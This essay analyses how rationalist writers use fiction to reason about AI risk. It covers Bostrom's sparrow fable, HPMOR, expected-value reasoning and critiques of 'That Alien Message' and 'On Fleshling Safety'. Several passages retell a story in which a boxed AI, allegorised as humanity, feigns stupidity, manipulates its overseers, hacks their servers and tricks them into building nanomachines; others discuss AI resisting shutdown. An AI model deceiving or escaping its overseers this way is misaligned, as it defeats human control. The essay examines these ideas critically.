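# How rationalist writers have used fiction to think through AI risk

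## Rationalist fiction and the decision tools it borrows

Since 2008, writers in the rationalist and effective altruism communities have used stories to think about choices that people must make before they know enough to make them well. Many of the stories are about artificial intelligence, particularly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014), his book for a wide readership on the dangers of such an AI, with a very short fable about sparrows.

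In Bostrom's fable, a flock of sparrows is tired from building nests, and one of them remarks how easy life would be with an owl to look after the old and the young and watch for the cat. Pastus, the flock's elder, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, objects that the flock should learn how to tame owls before it brings one home. Pastus answers that taming an owl sounds very hard and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off. The two or three sparrows who stay behind try to work out how to tame owls and find it hard, as Pastus predicted, because they have no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

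The sparrows face a small information-gathering dilemma, in which learning more would help but has drawbacks or dangers of its own. Studying owl-taming without an owl is safe but teaches them little, and they could learn a great deal from an owl if they took the risk of having one in the nest. Pastus mentions that a crow chick might do instead, and the sparrows could have practised on one, though what works on a crow may fail on an owl. Bostrom never gives the odds that an untamed owl would eat the flock, and he doesn't need to, since every reader already knows that owls eat small birds. That makes the fable quick to grasp. It also gives sceptics grounds to object, because the danger of a superintelligence is in dispute and Bostrom assumes it by using an owl to represent one.

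### The communities and their genre

The rationalists are the people around LessWrong, a forum for the study of reasoning, decisions and AI risk that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in February 2009. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing as a literary trend, follows the usual account of the trend's origin, which starts in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, the group blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members prioritize reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. The two groups overlap, but less than they once did. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with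 8.2% in 2020.

Rationalist fiction now means stories with consistent rules, competent characters, and problems a reader could solve from the text. The first definition was stricter. In *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers for novels that pass three tests. The hero must succeed by using techniques that other people in his world also study, rather than through a freakish gift. The author must tell the reader what some of those techniques are. And the reader must see the hero use them as events unfold, whereas a conventional mystery explains the reasoning at the end. Yudkowsky could name only two authors who had done this, A. E. van Vogt in the Null-A novels and Marc Stiegler in *David's Sling*.

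In his view, Sherlock Holmes fails because Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic, and no reader can learn to do the same. A commenter defended Holmes, saying that he usually explains a small deduction early in the story, which gives the reader a pattern for a later one, and that the clues for the later one are in the text. Another commenter criticized Holmes's maxim about eliminating the impossible, arguing that whatever remains is often less probable than a mistake in one of the eliminations. A third added that it is often less probable than an explanation nobody had considered. That last objection applies to every story in the genre, since the author decides which explanations exist.

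Later definitions still required fairness but relaxed the other requirements. LessWrong's page for fiction describes characters who think their way through fair problems that the reader could have solved first. Reddit's r/rational, a forum for the genre, has a fuller list, which a user copied into a thread started by ywecur. Under that list, nothing may happen only because the plot requires it, factions must fight over beliefs and values rather than because one side is "evil", and the fictional world must follow its own rules. The forum reserves the word "rationalist" for stories that meet these requirements and in which a character also uses scientific methods to explain something mysterious.

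### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

The main example is Yudkowsky's own *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which he published as a free online serial between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, so Harry arrives at the school of magic with a scientific education and starts running experiments on spells. The novel teaches ideas from cognitive science and philosophy. A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers who answered a survey in 2013 had found the site through it.

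Near the end of the story, Yudkowsky asked readers to work out how Harry could survive. At the end of chapter 113, Harry stands naked, holding only his wand, facing the revived Lord Voldemort and 36 followers. They will fire if he raises the wand or speaks in anything but Parseltongue, the snakes' language, in which nobody can lie. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours, until just after midnight Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If someone found one, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise it would get "a shorter and sadder ending". The solution could not rely on a rescuer, on powers the story had not already shown, or on a speech that turned Voldemort good.

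A reader who wanted Harry to talk his way out also had to write what he said. Yudkowsky cited Vinge's Principle, named after the science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, the idea that anyone who knows exactly what a smart mind would do must be at least that smart. Harry could therefore think of anything a reader could think of, but nothing more. The same limit holds for anyone who writes a superintelligence into a story, because the machine's plan, as written, can be no better than the best one the author could devise.

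Readers logged and sorted more than 1,800 submissions. In some, Harry bargained with his knowledge or tunnelled into the ground, while others conceded defeat. Several found Yudkowsky's intended solution, partial Transfiguration, a technique Harry had discovered for transforming part of an object without changing the rest. In the published chapter, Harry uses it to make a thread too fine to see and kills all the followers with it. In a *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* discussion thread, a reader objected that looping a thin thread over a head several metres away is tricky even without wind, and that Harry does it 36 times, perfectly, on the first attempt, without moving his wand or letting his expression give him away.

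Yudkowsky had rehearsed this earlier, at chapter 80, by letting readers guess how Harry would get a friend out of a prison sentence. In HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, he reported that readers had collectively found nearly every element of the answer. He also noticed that many had passed over simple and obvious solutions, and that some suspected him of planting the correct hints as decoys. "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author," he told them. But the same note shows how hard it is to solve a fictional problem without reasoning about the author. The one large element readers had missed was a payment of money, and Yudkowsky suggested that they might have found it by remembering Conservation of Detail, the convention that a detail in a story is there for a reason. That convention describes how authors write, so it doesn't help someone facing a real unknown, where nobody has picked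 out the relevant evidence beforehand.

The rules do constrain the author, though. Yudkowsky told Gretta, in *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), that he had planned for Harry to break out of the wizards' prison on a rocket Harry made without help, but then realized that the attempt would kill him. He could have written that it worked, but he said that readers would not have believed it and Harry would not have tried it, so he had to change the plot. Asking whether a sensible character would refuse to follow a plan is an easy way to test whether a scenario is coherent, but it can't show whether the story's world resembles ours.

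### The argument against fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), published more than two years before HPMOR began, Yudkowsky argued against bringing stories into arguments about the future. He wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, and he explained why he would not start from those stories. Fictional evidence is an event in a story that somebody treats as if it showed something about the real world.

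He began by noting that storytellers, unlike forecasters, have to entertain. He quoted Bostrom, who had pointed out in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than human heroes repelling a robot invasion.

Even if a careful reader corrects for that bias, a deeper problem remains. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero creeps into an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, with the last 5% going to outcomes too minor to list. A whole book written this way would be unreadable. So the novelist settles every detail, and the reader then groups them all under a short name such as "The Matrix",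 as though they were a single thing.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. By the conjunction rule, two claims are never more likely to both be true than either one is alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If a story needs five things to happen, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 33%. With twenty such details, the probability drops to about 1%. Yet people often find a detailed story more probable than a plainer claim it contains. Psychologists have produced this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, in many experiments.

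Yudkowsky then considered where hypotheses come from. He counted evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Someone who asks whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one possibility among 2 to the power of 100, which he called a 100-bit proposition. It would take about 98 bits of evidence to narrow the field to four candidates and make this one worth discussing, and only a handful more to make it nearly certain. Starting with a yes-or-no question about *The Matrix* skips the narrowing, which requires almost all the evidence.

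Fiction also frames the discussion. A conversation about AI that opens with *The Terminator* becomes one about armies and who would win, and leaves out the many different minds an engineer might build and how much depends on the starting conditions. Yudkowsky compared this to a debate on gun control in which one side gets to introduce the other.

Yudkowsky's last group of claims concerns memory. He wrote that viewers do not believe the Terminator films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the series. Yet people ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as though the war had happened on another planet. He admitted to making the same mistake. When someone cited Vinge's character Tunç Blumenthal as a sign that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence, Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had been crippled by losing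 most of his hardware. He then realized that people could properly say only that Vinge chose to depict Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his best forecast. Yudkowsky thought the worst damage was that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations.

The claims about probability don't depend on human psychology, but those about memory rest mostly on Yudkowsky's impression of his past conversations, and he hedged them accordingly. His point about narrowing also counts partly in fiction's favor. If finding a hypothesis worth examining is most of the work, then a story that draws readers' attention to a neglected possibility helps them somewhat. But it doesn't show that the possibility deserved attention, because the author may have chosen it for its drama.

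Yudkowsky went on to write some of the community's most influential fiction, starting in 2008 with *That Alien Message*. This is largely consistent with his 2007 argument, which was only against using fiction as a source of knowledge. LessWrong's page for fiction quotes him as saying, "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." A reader of HPMOR can get practice in noticing confusion, for example, but should not believe something because it happened to Harry. In 2025, people still disagreed about whether his own parables about AI keep to that limit.

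Yudkowsky also ran into the single-line problem as an author. Some HPMOR readers used clues in the text to build a good case that the sinister Professor Quirrell was Harry himself, travelling back in time. Yudkowsky had never intended this reading, and he told Gretta that he missed it because he had only the true version of events in his head, while his readers were considering several. His readers were therefore doing something closer to forecasting than he was.

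### Plausible and accurate

A story can convince readers without being right. Its narrative plausibility is how believable its events feel to a reader, while its technical accuracy is whether those events could happen, given what science and engineering have established.

*Terminator 2* (1991) has a great deal of the first and not much of the second. Skynet, a military computer system, becomes self-aware, and when its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. The survivors fight robot soldiers, and both sides send machines back in time. Each event seems to follow from the last while the film runs, but the problems show afterwards. Even setting aside the time travel, nobody ever invents Skynet's design, because engineers develop it from a chip they salvaged from a robot that Skynet itself sent back. And a machine that could out-think humankind would have little reason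 to fight it with humanoid robots that people can shoot. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that the marching armies keep people from thinking of a superintelligence that wins without a battle.

Even so, some rationalist writers suspect that the film has done more than anything else to make the public worry about AI. That is a guess, but a reasonable one. The film's idea that a capable AI has a reason to resist being switched off is also technically sound, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once it is off. But the film presents this idea alongside time travel and gives audiences no way to tell which is realistic.

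Fiction can also win support for rationalists' views without showing that those views are accurate. James Miller, an economist and a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" in 2012, since its lessons in reasoning might help readers overcome their doubts about an apocalypse that sounds pseudoscientific. They may do so, but a reader who warms to Yudkowsky's views on AI because Harry is clever has no more evidence about AI than a reader frightened by *Terminator 2*.

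### Expected value and the price of finding out

The decisions in these stories mostly have one shape: act, hold back, or find out more first. Decision theory has standard tools for it. The expected value of an act is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For an act *a* with outcomes numbered 1 to *n*, that is

EV(a) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each *p* is a probability and each *v* a value. The value of information is how much better one's best decision becomes, on average, if one can learn something first:

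VOI = Σ P(r) × max EV(a | r) − max EV(a)

Here *r* is a possible result of the inquiry, the sum runs over all the results, and "max" selects the best available act. The first term describes someone who chooses after seeing the result, and the second describes someone who must choose now.

In this example, an act is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Doing nothing is worth 0. A perfect test always shows whether the act is safe or dangerous, and a risky version of that test has a probability *q* of causing the harm itself.

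| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act blind | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) | −12 |
| Abstain | | 0 |
| Perfect, harmless test, then choose | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Perfect test that triggers the harm with chance *q* | (1 − q) × 8 + q × (−100) | 8 − 108q |

Someone who cannot test should abstain. A harmless test raises the average outcome from 0 to 8, so the information is worth 8. A free and harmless test can never make things worse, because one can always ignore the result. If the test itself can do the damage, with probability *q*, its advantage shrinks quickly as *q* rises. The advantage reaches zero when *q* is 8/108, about 7.4%, and above that point it is better to abstain without testing.

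Small changes to the set-up change the answer a lot. If the chance of danger is below about 9.1%, acting without testing is better than abstaining. If the harm is −1,000 instead of −100, the harmless test is still worth 8, but the tolerable risk from a dangerous test falls to about 0.8%. People do not agree on what number to assign to human extinction, and the larger they make it, the less risk a test may carry.

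The value of a test also depends on how it can go wrong. The formula 8 − 108q applies when testing can cause the harm even if the act would have been safe. If the test instead does damage only when the thing being tested is dangerous, and then with probability *t*, its value is 8 − 20*t*, which stays positive until *t* reaches 40%. At 100% the value is −12, the same as acting blind, because the test is then equivalent to the act. If the sparrows can learn about owls only by raising one, their *t* is close to 100%. Scronkfinkle hopes that some other kind of study would have a smaller *t*.

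### The empty sky

Several rationalist stories set the choice in space and draw on an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The universe is vast and old, and a civilisation moving at a small fraction of the speed of light could cross our galaxy in some millions of years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation.

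In the 1990s Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, named the missing explanation the Great Filter. It is whatever step makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter may be behind us, if life almost never begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations that reach our stage nearly always destroy themselves. AI is an awkward candidate for a filter ahead of us, because a superintelligence that killed its makers might well spread through space in their place, and then the sky would not look empty.

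## That Alien Message and On Fleshling Safety, where humans and machines change places

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, so potential Einsteins are one in a thousand rather than one in a million. One night a star changes brightness, and 1.005 seconds later another one does. Each star gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars lie at very different distances, yet their light reaches Earth in perfect sequence. Through telescopes in high orbit, the changes appear slightly out of step, so whatever is causing them is aiming at Earth.

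Most people decide at once that it is a message in binary. A few careful thinkers object that anything able to dim a star could have used a big flashlight, and that calling it a "message" assumes a lot about the sender's motives. Somebody puts the data on the internet despite warnings that it might be harmful.

The bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of eight. After 512 groups of 32, the pattern repeats with small changes, like the second row of a picture. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). That is about seven weeks and half a megabyte of data.

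Physicists spend the next ten years on it, and two theories survive: the grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under fixed rules. Because it is easy to invent a complicated theory that fits data already seen, someone occasionally shows a group of brilliant students only the first 32 rows and checks how well their models predict the other 224. Both theories pass. Then the stars flicker again, and the second grid shows the five-dimensional objects slightly moved, which rules out the automaton. The third grid, ten years later, reveals acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

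Millennia later, the frames show creatures with tentacles moving objects and making signs, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright, and that Earth is a simulation running on one of their computers. They now face an information-gathering dilemma of their own, because probing the simulation for bugs might show them a way out but might also crash the only world they have. They leave the bugs alone, study the senders instead, and pretend to be stupid.

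Most of humanity goes into frozen storage while nine supergeniuses at a time keep watch. After a million years, the aliens explain how to signal back. The humans persuade them to provide internet access, break into their servers and read their physics papers. They then design proteins and trick an alien into mixing vials that arrive by post. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster.

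### What the reversal is for

In "That Alien Message," the humans stand for an AI, and the slow, tentacled creatures stand for the people who build and oversee it. Not every reader saw this. One asked in the comments whether the Earth people were collectively the AI, and another confirmed it. A reader who had given up three-quarters of the way through went back and finished the story after learning there was a twist.

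The twist works because readers learn whom the guards represent only after they have sided with the humans for the whole story and probably approved of each step, including when the humans feign stupidity and manipulate the guards. A standard proposal for handling a dangerous AI was to keep it in a "box", a sealed computer with a narrow channel to its operators. Yudkowsky puts the reader inside the box, where the operators look slow and careless.

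In "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky claims that a good enough reasoner can learn far more from a little data than people expect, and he interrupts the story to argue for this directly. He also claims that intelligence and speed together would be enough to escape confinement, but here he relies on circumstances he chose. He made the humans 60 billion times faster than their captors, and had the aliens connect them to the internet within about half an hour and never grow suspicious. He also made computing hardware melt whenever anyone on Earth tried to build a powerful AI, and admitted that he needed this only to keep flesh-and-blood people in the story. Several readers thought of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which Lem chose a very different outcome for an attempt to decode a message from the stars.

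A sceptical commenter summarised the story's lesson as a warning that we could be in danger if we built an AI as smart as billions of very smart people, ran it a hundred trillion times faster than ourselves and ignored it, so we shouldn't do that. Someone replied that the danger of an absurd case doesn't make milder cases safe. That is correct, but the absurd case doesn't show that milder ones are dangerous either, and the story doesn't include a milder case.

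Yudkowsky also says little about motive. The humans worry that the aliens combine great power with great stupidity, and are soon planning their escape. One reader asked why the humans would turn on their creators, and guessed that most people would worship whoever ran their simulation. Another answered that an AI needs no grudge, because people who can interfere with it limit what it can achieve. A 2024 animation of the story, with a heavily adapted script that Yudkowsky reviewed, gives a clearer reason: the aliens could switch the simulation off, so nobody inside it is safe. In the original, readers must supply the fear of death themselves, and they do so easily because the characters are human. People disagree about whether an AI would have anything that plays the same role.

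### Three frames of a falling apple

People sometimes told Yudkowsky that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from finite data. He agreed, but said the limit is far higher than they imagine. One new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repeated data adds no information, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

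Those limits are loose. Someone who discards half of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs 30 bits to narrow a billion down to one, and someone who discards only a quarter needs about 72. A single grid has more than four million bits. So whether the data are relevant to the question usually matters more than how much data there is.

Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can carry out. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight, roughly 2^(−L) for a program L bits long. It then discards the programs that fail to reproduce the data. Yudkowsky wrote that even his civilisation of geniuses comes nowhere near this standard. His most contested claim was that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple,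 though perhaps not as its dominant hypothesis. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame, if it saw a bent blade of grass.

General relativity is Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time. Newton's older law of gravity is an excellent approximation to it in everyday conditions, and that is the difficulty. Data can separate two theories only if the theories predict different data. Bayes' rule puts this in a line:

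P(GR | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | GR) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(GR) / P(Newton)]

The left side compares the two theories after the frames, and the last bracket compares them before the frames. The middle bracket contains everything the frames contribute.

Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to Newtonian gravity is about 7 parts in 10 billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple starting from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. The correction to that distance is about 15 trillionths of a metre, less than the width of an atom and tens of millions of times smaller than a pixel that covers a millimetre. Even a perfect camera would not help much, because a reasoner that did not know the Earth's mass would explain the difference by a very slightly different strength of gravity. The middle bracket therefore equals 1, and the frames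 do not change the odds.

So the reasoner has only its initial preference for simple theories to judge by. Under Solomonoff's weights, if the shortest program for general relativity is five bits longer than the shortest one for Newton's theory, the odds against general relativity are 32 to 1, and a careful reasoner would still consider it. If it is 100 bits longer, the odds are about 10³⁰ to 1.

Two positions give a speed, and a third gives an acceleration, which is why the third grid matters so much to the physicists in the story. But three frames cannot even confirm that the acceleration is constant, because some parabola passes through any three points.

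The fullest critique came in 2023 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, who granted that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. Two images of a slightly turning apple might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. After that the returns diminish fast, and a superintelligence would have trouble reaching even Newton. Two apples that fall side by side accelerate equally and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. They do attract, but for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart the force is about three trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes several billion times harder. (titotal put the resulting acceleration about ten times too low, by forgetting to divide by the apple's mass. It makes no difference to the argument.)

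The reasoner would have to suppose an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture to explain the fall by attraction. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

But the spaceship example can support either side. Einstein began from the thought that a person in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity, so a reasoner that took the spaceship seriously would be near the idea behind general relativity, though still a long way from the equations.

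titotal also illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invited readers to work out how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Near the end came the confession that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Some defenders replied that a real photograph holds more than the apple's motion, such as shadows and the bending of light in water drops, and that a world with apples in it needs chemistry, which Newton's physics alone cannot provide. The first reply is fair, although an ordinary webcam records only three broad bands of colour, and that is a poor substitute for a spectrum.

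In the best defence, a commenter argued that Newton's theory seems simpler than Einstein's only because of how people learn physics. Einstein's field equations fit on one short line, and a mind used to the geometry of curved spaces might find them at least as natural. The critic replied that anyone programming a falling apple would use Newton's laws, or something simpler still. The commenter answered that this confuses how easily a law runs on a computer with how briefly it can be stated, and that only the second matters in Solomonoff induction. The critic then conceded that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, knowledge that three frames of an apple do not contain. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames, and remarked that Yudkowsky sometimes claims more than his larger point needs.

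Another commenter raised a complication for both of them. A hypothesis about the pixels must include both the laws of physics and an account of how those laws produce this camera pointing at this apple, and that account is probably much longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner might therefore accept more complicated laws if they made the rest of the hypothesis shorter, so comparing the equations for the laws isn't enough to settle the matter.

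Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, not that the apple would confirm it. titotal acknowledged this weaker reading but set it aside, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations without having deduced anything. On this reading the claim is true, but the apple is irrelevant, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, some weight before the camera is on. If Yudkowsky meant that the frames would make general relativity more probable than its simpler rival, the claim is false. His broader point, that people underestimate what a strong reasoner could extract from ordinary data, is much more plausible than his example.

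In 2008, one reader asked for a small experiment, which was to give a learning program a few frames of a falling ball and see what it came up with. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that anyone with an AI capable of passing the test has either already made it safe or is about to die. That may be true of a full superintelligence, but it is a weak reason not to try the experiment on something smaller.

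### Two machines discuss humanity

*On Fleshling Safety* (2025), a 23,000-word dialogue by Yudkowsky, returns to the question of what counts as simple. He again puts humans in the AI's place, but this time he writes from the machines' point of view. The machines are Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names scramble those of Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors in Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Yudkowsky asks readers to treat the piece as nonfiction in a fictional frame.

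In "On Fleshling Safety," Trapaucius has seeded a lifeless planet with a simple self-copying chemical to see whether "fleshlings" could arise without a designer. When he visited 20,000 years ago, he found creatures chipping stones into axes and hunting with bows. Klurl says "Oh no" and insists they leave for the planet at once. On the way, they argue over whether running the ship with its shields up is worth the expense, and they have to decide before they can learn more.

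Trapaucius gives several arguments that fleshlings are harmless. They cannot multiply 64-bit numbers, even after a lifetime of examples. Their hands would shred before they could spin a centrifuge fast enough to enrich uranium. None of them lives long enough to learn all the skills needed to build a nuclear weapon, and their brains run ten million times slower than his. They took a million years to get from fire to the bow, so a straight-line extrapolation would predict little change in 20,000. Klurl replies that Trapaucius stops at each obstacle without asking how a mind might get around it. Creatures with weak hands and short lives can build machines and divide the work. Their slow brains even weaken Trapaucius's case, because fleshlings must have needed very little thought to get as far as they did.

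The longest debate is about what fleshlings want. Machine parents build "korrigibility" into their children, a disposition to accept a parent's corrections. The word plays on "corrigibility", AI researchers' term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Trapaucius has seen fleshling children obey their parents, so he concludes that fleshlings are korrigible, if a bit unreliable, and will obey him as the parent of them all. He expects them to give him half of their precious metals in gratitude, and he raises that share to two-thirds and then three-quarters as the argument goes on.

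Klurl answers that many different mechanisms would make a child listen to its parents some of the time. Natural selection had no reason to favor the one machines use, and might have produced something like love, imitation and respect instead. These could look like korrigibility when a child is with its parents but fail when a stranger lands and demands iridium. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because his language has a short word for it and his mind already contains the code. To predict an alien, he should judge a mechanism's simplicity by how many bits it takes to specify, rather than by the length of its name. The defender of general relativity made nearly the same argument about people who find Newton simple.

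When the two machines arrive, they detect radio, and then thousands of nuclear warheads on missiles. Trapaucius announces that he was right, because the missiles could not catch his ship. He also discovers that humans have religion, and takes it as proof that they long to obey their creator. The machines seize a woman, Karissa Sivar, and calibrate a lie detector by ordering her to give right and wrong answers to sums. She guesses what they are doing, and tenses up and raises her voice whenever they order her to lie, so they calibrate the detector to signs that she can leave out later. Then she talks them into handing over their data and leaving.

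Now that people have seen what machine minds can do, Earth's countries and companies rush to build AI, mostly with the chips they already have, and one AI starts to turn itself into a superintelligence. Before it can finish, a device buried in a mountain blows up and sterilizes the Earth. Hidden circuitry, which an older intelligence had placed in every machine mind to prevent rivals, had made Trapaucius build the device billions of years earlier without knowing it. So Klurl was right about what humans could do and what they might want, but humans were never a danger to the machines. One commenter noticed that this partly vindicates Trapaucius, who kept saying that the galaxy was by default a safe and comfortable place.

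Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was writing for people who think that training an AI to behave well gives it a reason to want what its trainers want. In the story, natural selection stands for the training, and humans stand for the resulting AI. One reader objected that Trapaucius is too easy a target because he thinks korrigibility is natural for any mind, whereas people who trust today's language models usually make a narrower claim, which Klurl never has to answer. They think the models have learned from human writing what following instructions means, and that further training has got them to do it well enough.

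### Is the real Earth fair evidence?

The longest argument in the comments was over whether Yudkowsky had broken his own rule against fictional evidence. One critic argued that Klurl is right only by coincidence, and wrote a parody to show that refuting bad arguments against a prediction doesn't support the prediction. In the parody, two characters wait for a random circuit to print a number. One fears that it will be 8,888,888,888. The other says this is improbable, but defends the claim with worse and worse arguments, ending with a proof that the number must be 147. The circuit then prints 8,888,888,888, and the first character claims to have won.

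The critic thought Klurl does the same. Readers agree when Klurl worries about nuclear weapons because they know how Earth turned out, but nothing Klurl has heard points to that future in particular. The critic asked why chipped stones should alarm Klurl more than beaver dams or spiders' webs, and why Klurl was in such a hurry when hurrying would nearly always be a mistake.

The defender answered that Klurl isn't predicting nuclear weapons. Klurl names them as one possibility among many and says that Trapaucius has no right to rule them out. Yudkowsky chose possibilities that came true, which makes Klurl look uncannily lucky and the story somewhat less believable. But readers already understand the examples, and nobody can complain that they are impossible.

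The critic thought this made things worse, because if the piece is really nonfiction, letting the plot confirm Klurl gives the argument unearned support. The defender replied that using the real Earth is perhaps the only way such a story can avoid fictional evidence, since the examples are facts. If Yudkowsky had invented a planet, readers could have said that nothing like it would ever happen.

The critic did not accept this, because although Earth is real, Yudkowsky chose to have it appear in the plot at the moment when it settles the debate. People really do pray and win lotteries, but a story in which someone prays and then wins is still fictional evidence for prayer. The critic would even have preferred the machines to find *Star Trek* technology, because nobody would have mistaken that for a serious forecast.

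The defender then proposed that a story cheats when its outcome is unrepresentative in a way that supports its moral. The lottery story cheats because most people who pray do not win. A story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, because that is roughly what happens. A rare outcome can be fair too. If a card player wishes on a star for a royal flush and gets a full house, the hand is unlikely, but its rarity doesn't support the moral that wishing doesn't work. Two people can accept this test and still disagree about whether a given story is fair, because they disagree about what the world is like.

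The defender then distinguished two possible complaints. One was that the planet was more dangerous than the set-up justified, in which case Yudkowsky probably disagreed with the critic about the odds. The other was that Klurl's guesses match the facts too well. The defender agreed that they do, but said the moral does not depend on it. The critic was making the second complaint and replied that the moral does depend on it, because an author who shows one speaker repeatedly guessing right, in an obvious allegory of his own dispute, cannot claim that readers weren't meant to notice. The defender admitted that some readers might come away thinking the future is more predictable than it is, but saw no way to prevent this without doing equal harm elsewhere. The critic called that a failure of imagination, since Yudkowsky could have shown how many outcomes were possible, or let Klurl come close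 and miss.

Each of them was right about a different claim. Trapaucius says that creatures who cannot multiply large numbers or live for long *cannot* build nuclear weapons. One real case is enough to refute that, no matter who put it in the story or why. But one case is weak evidence of how often such creatures become dangerous, and this one is especially weak because readers were certain to find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose. As another commenter pointed out, if somebody seeded many Earths, very few of them might produce a technological civilisation.

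Klurl can justify his decision about the shields with a weaker assumption than the critic supposed. An attack only has to be likely enough that the expected loss outweighs the fuel used. He says that calling the risk small would be claiming to know too much. The critic found this odd coming from Yudkowsky, who has mocked the argument that a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies drastic action. But a risk of unknown size is different from one known to be tiny, and given the facts Klurl has, using fuel for the shields looks sensible.

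Another reader found a problem with the debate about motives. Klurl insists that the space of possible minds is vast, but then, from very little evidence, he lists love, imitation and respect, which are close to what humans feel. If he can get that close, natural selection must narrow the possibilities a good deal, and perhaps training does the same for AI. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that he only borrowed the list from real life so that readers would recognize it, but then Klurl's success is no evidence of how predictable an alien's motives are.

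### Arguing from a reversal

The philosopher Ian Stoner has defended the use of stories in arguments of this kind. His example is Eileen Gunn's "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", in which an office worker named Margaret buys radical genetic enhancements to help her get a management job. Readers can see that the enhancements will probably not make her life better. Stoner argues that our position is similar enough to Margaret's for the story to support an argument from analogy that such enhancements would probably be a mistake for us too. Readers can check the similarity without trusting Gunn, by looking at offices and at why people want to get ahead in them.

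The escape in *That Alien Message* does badly on this test, for reasons given by a commenter on the 2024 animation, who called it a really fun story but a really bad analogy for AI risk. The humans have a whole universe to compute with and experiment in, whereas an AI has only the hardware its owners allow it. The aliens have apparently never met anything like humanity before, but a dangerous AI would follow many weaker ones, whose misbehaviour would put people on their guard. So far this has held, as AI companies have released a long series of weaker models and studied how they misbehave. The commenter also ridiculed the idea that a video of five-dimensional creatures touching a rock could reveal how they reproduce. In each case, Yudkowsky chose the version that makes the escape more likely to succeed.

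Another commenter replied that no analogy is strong enough to rely on, because "reasoning by analogy isn't real reasoning". Someone who reasons that way picks whichever story they know that most resembles the present and acts as if it were happening again. A better reasoner uses stories to test and improve a general model, then relies on the model, even in situations unlike any of the stories. The commenter meant this as a defence of the animation, which nobody should have expected to be more than material for such a model. A third commenter called the animation a fairly reasonable aid to intuition about why AIs far more capable than people would be a serious problem if they had the wrong goals.

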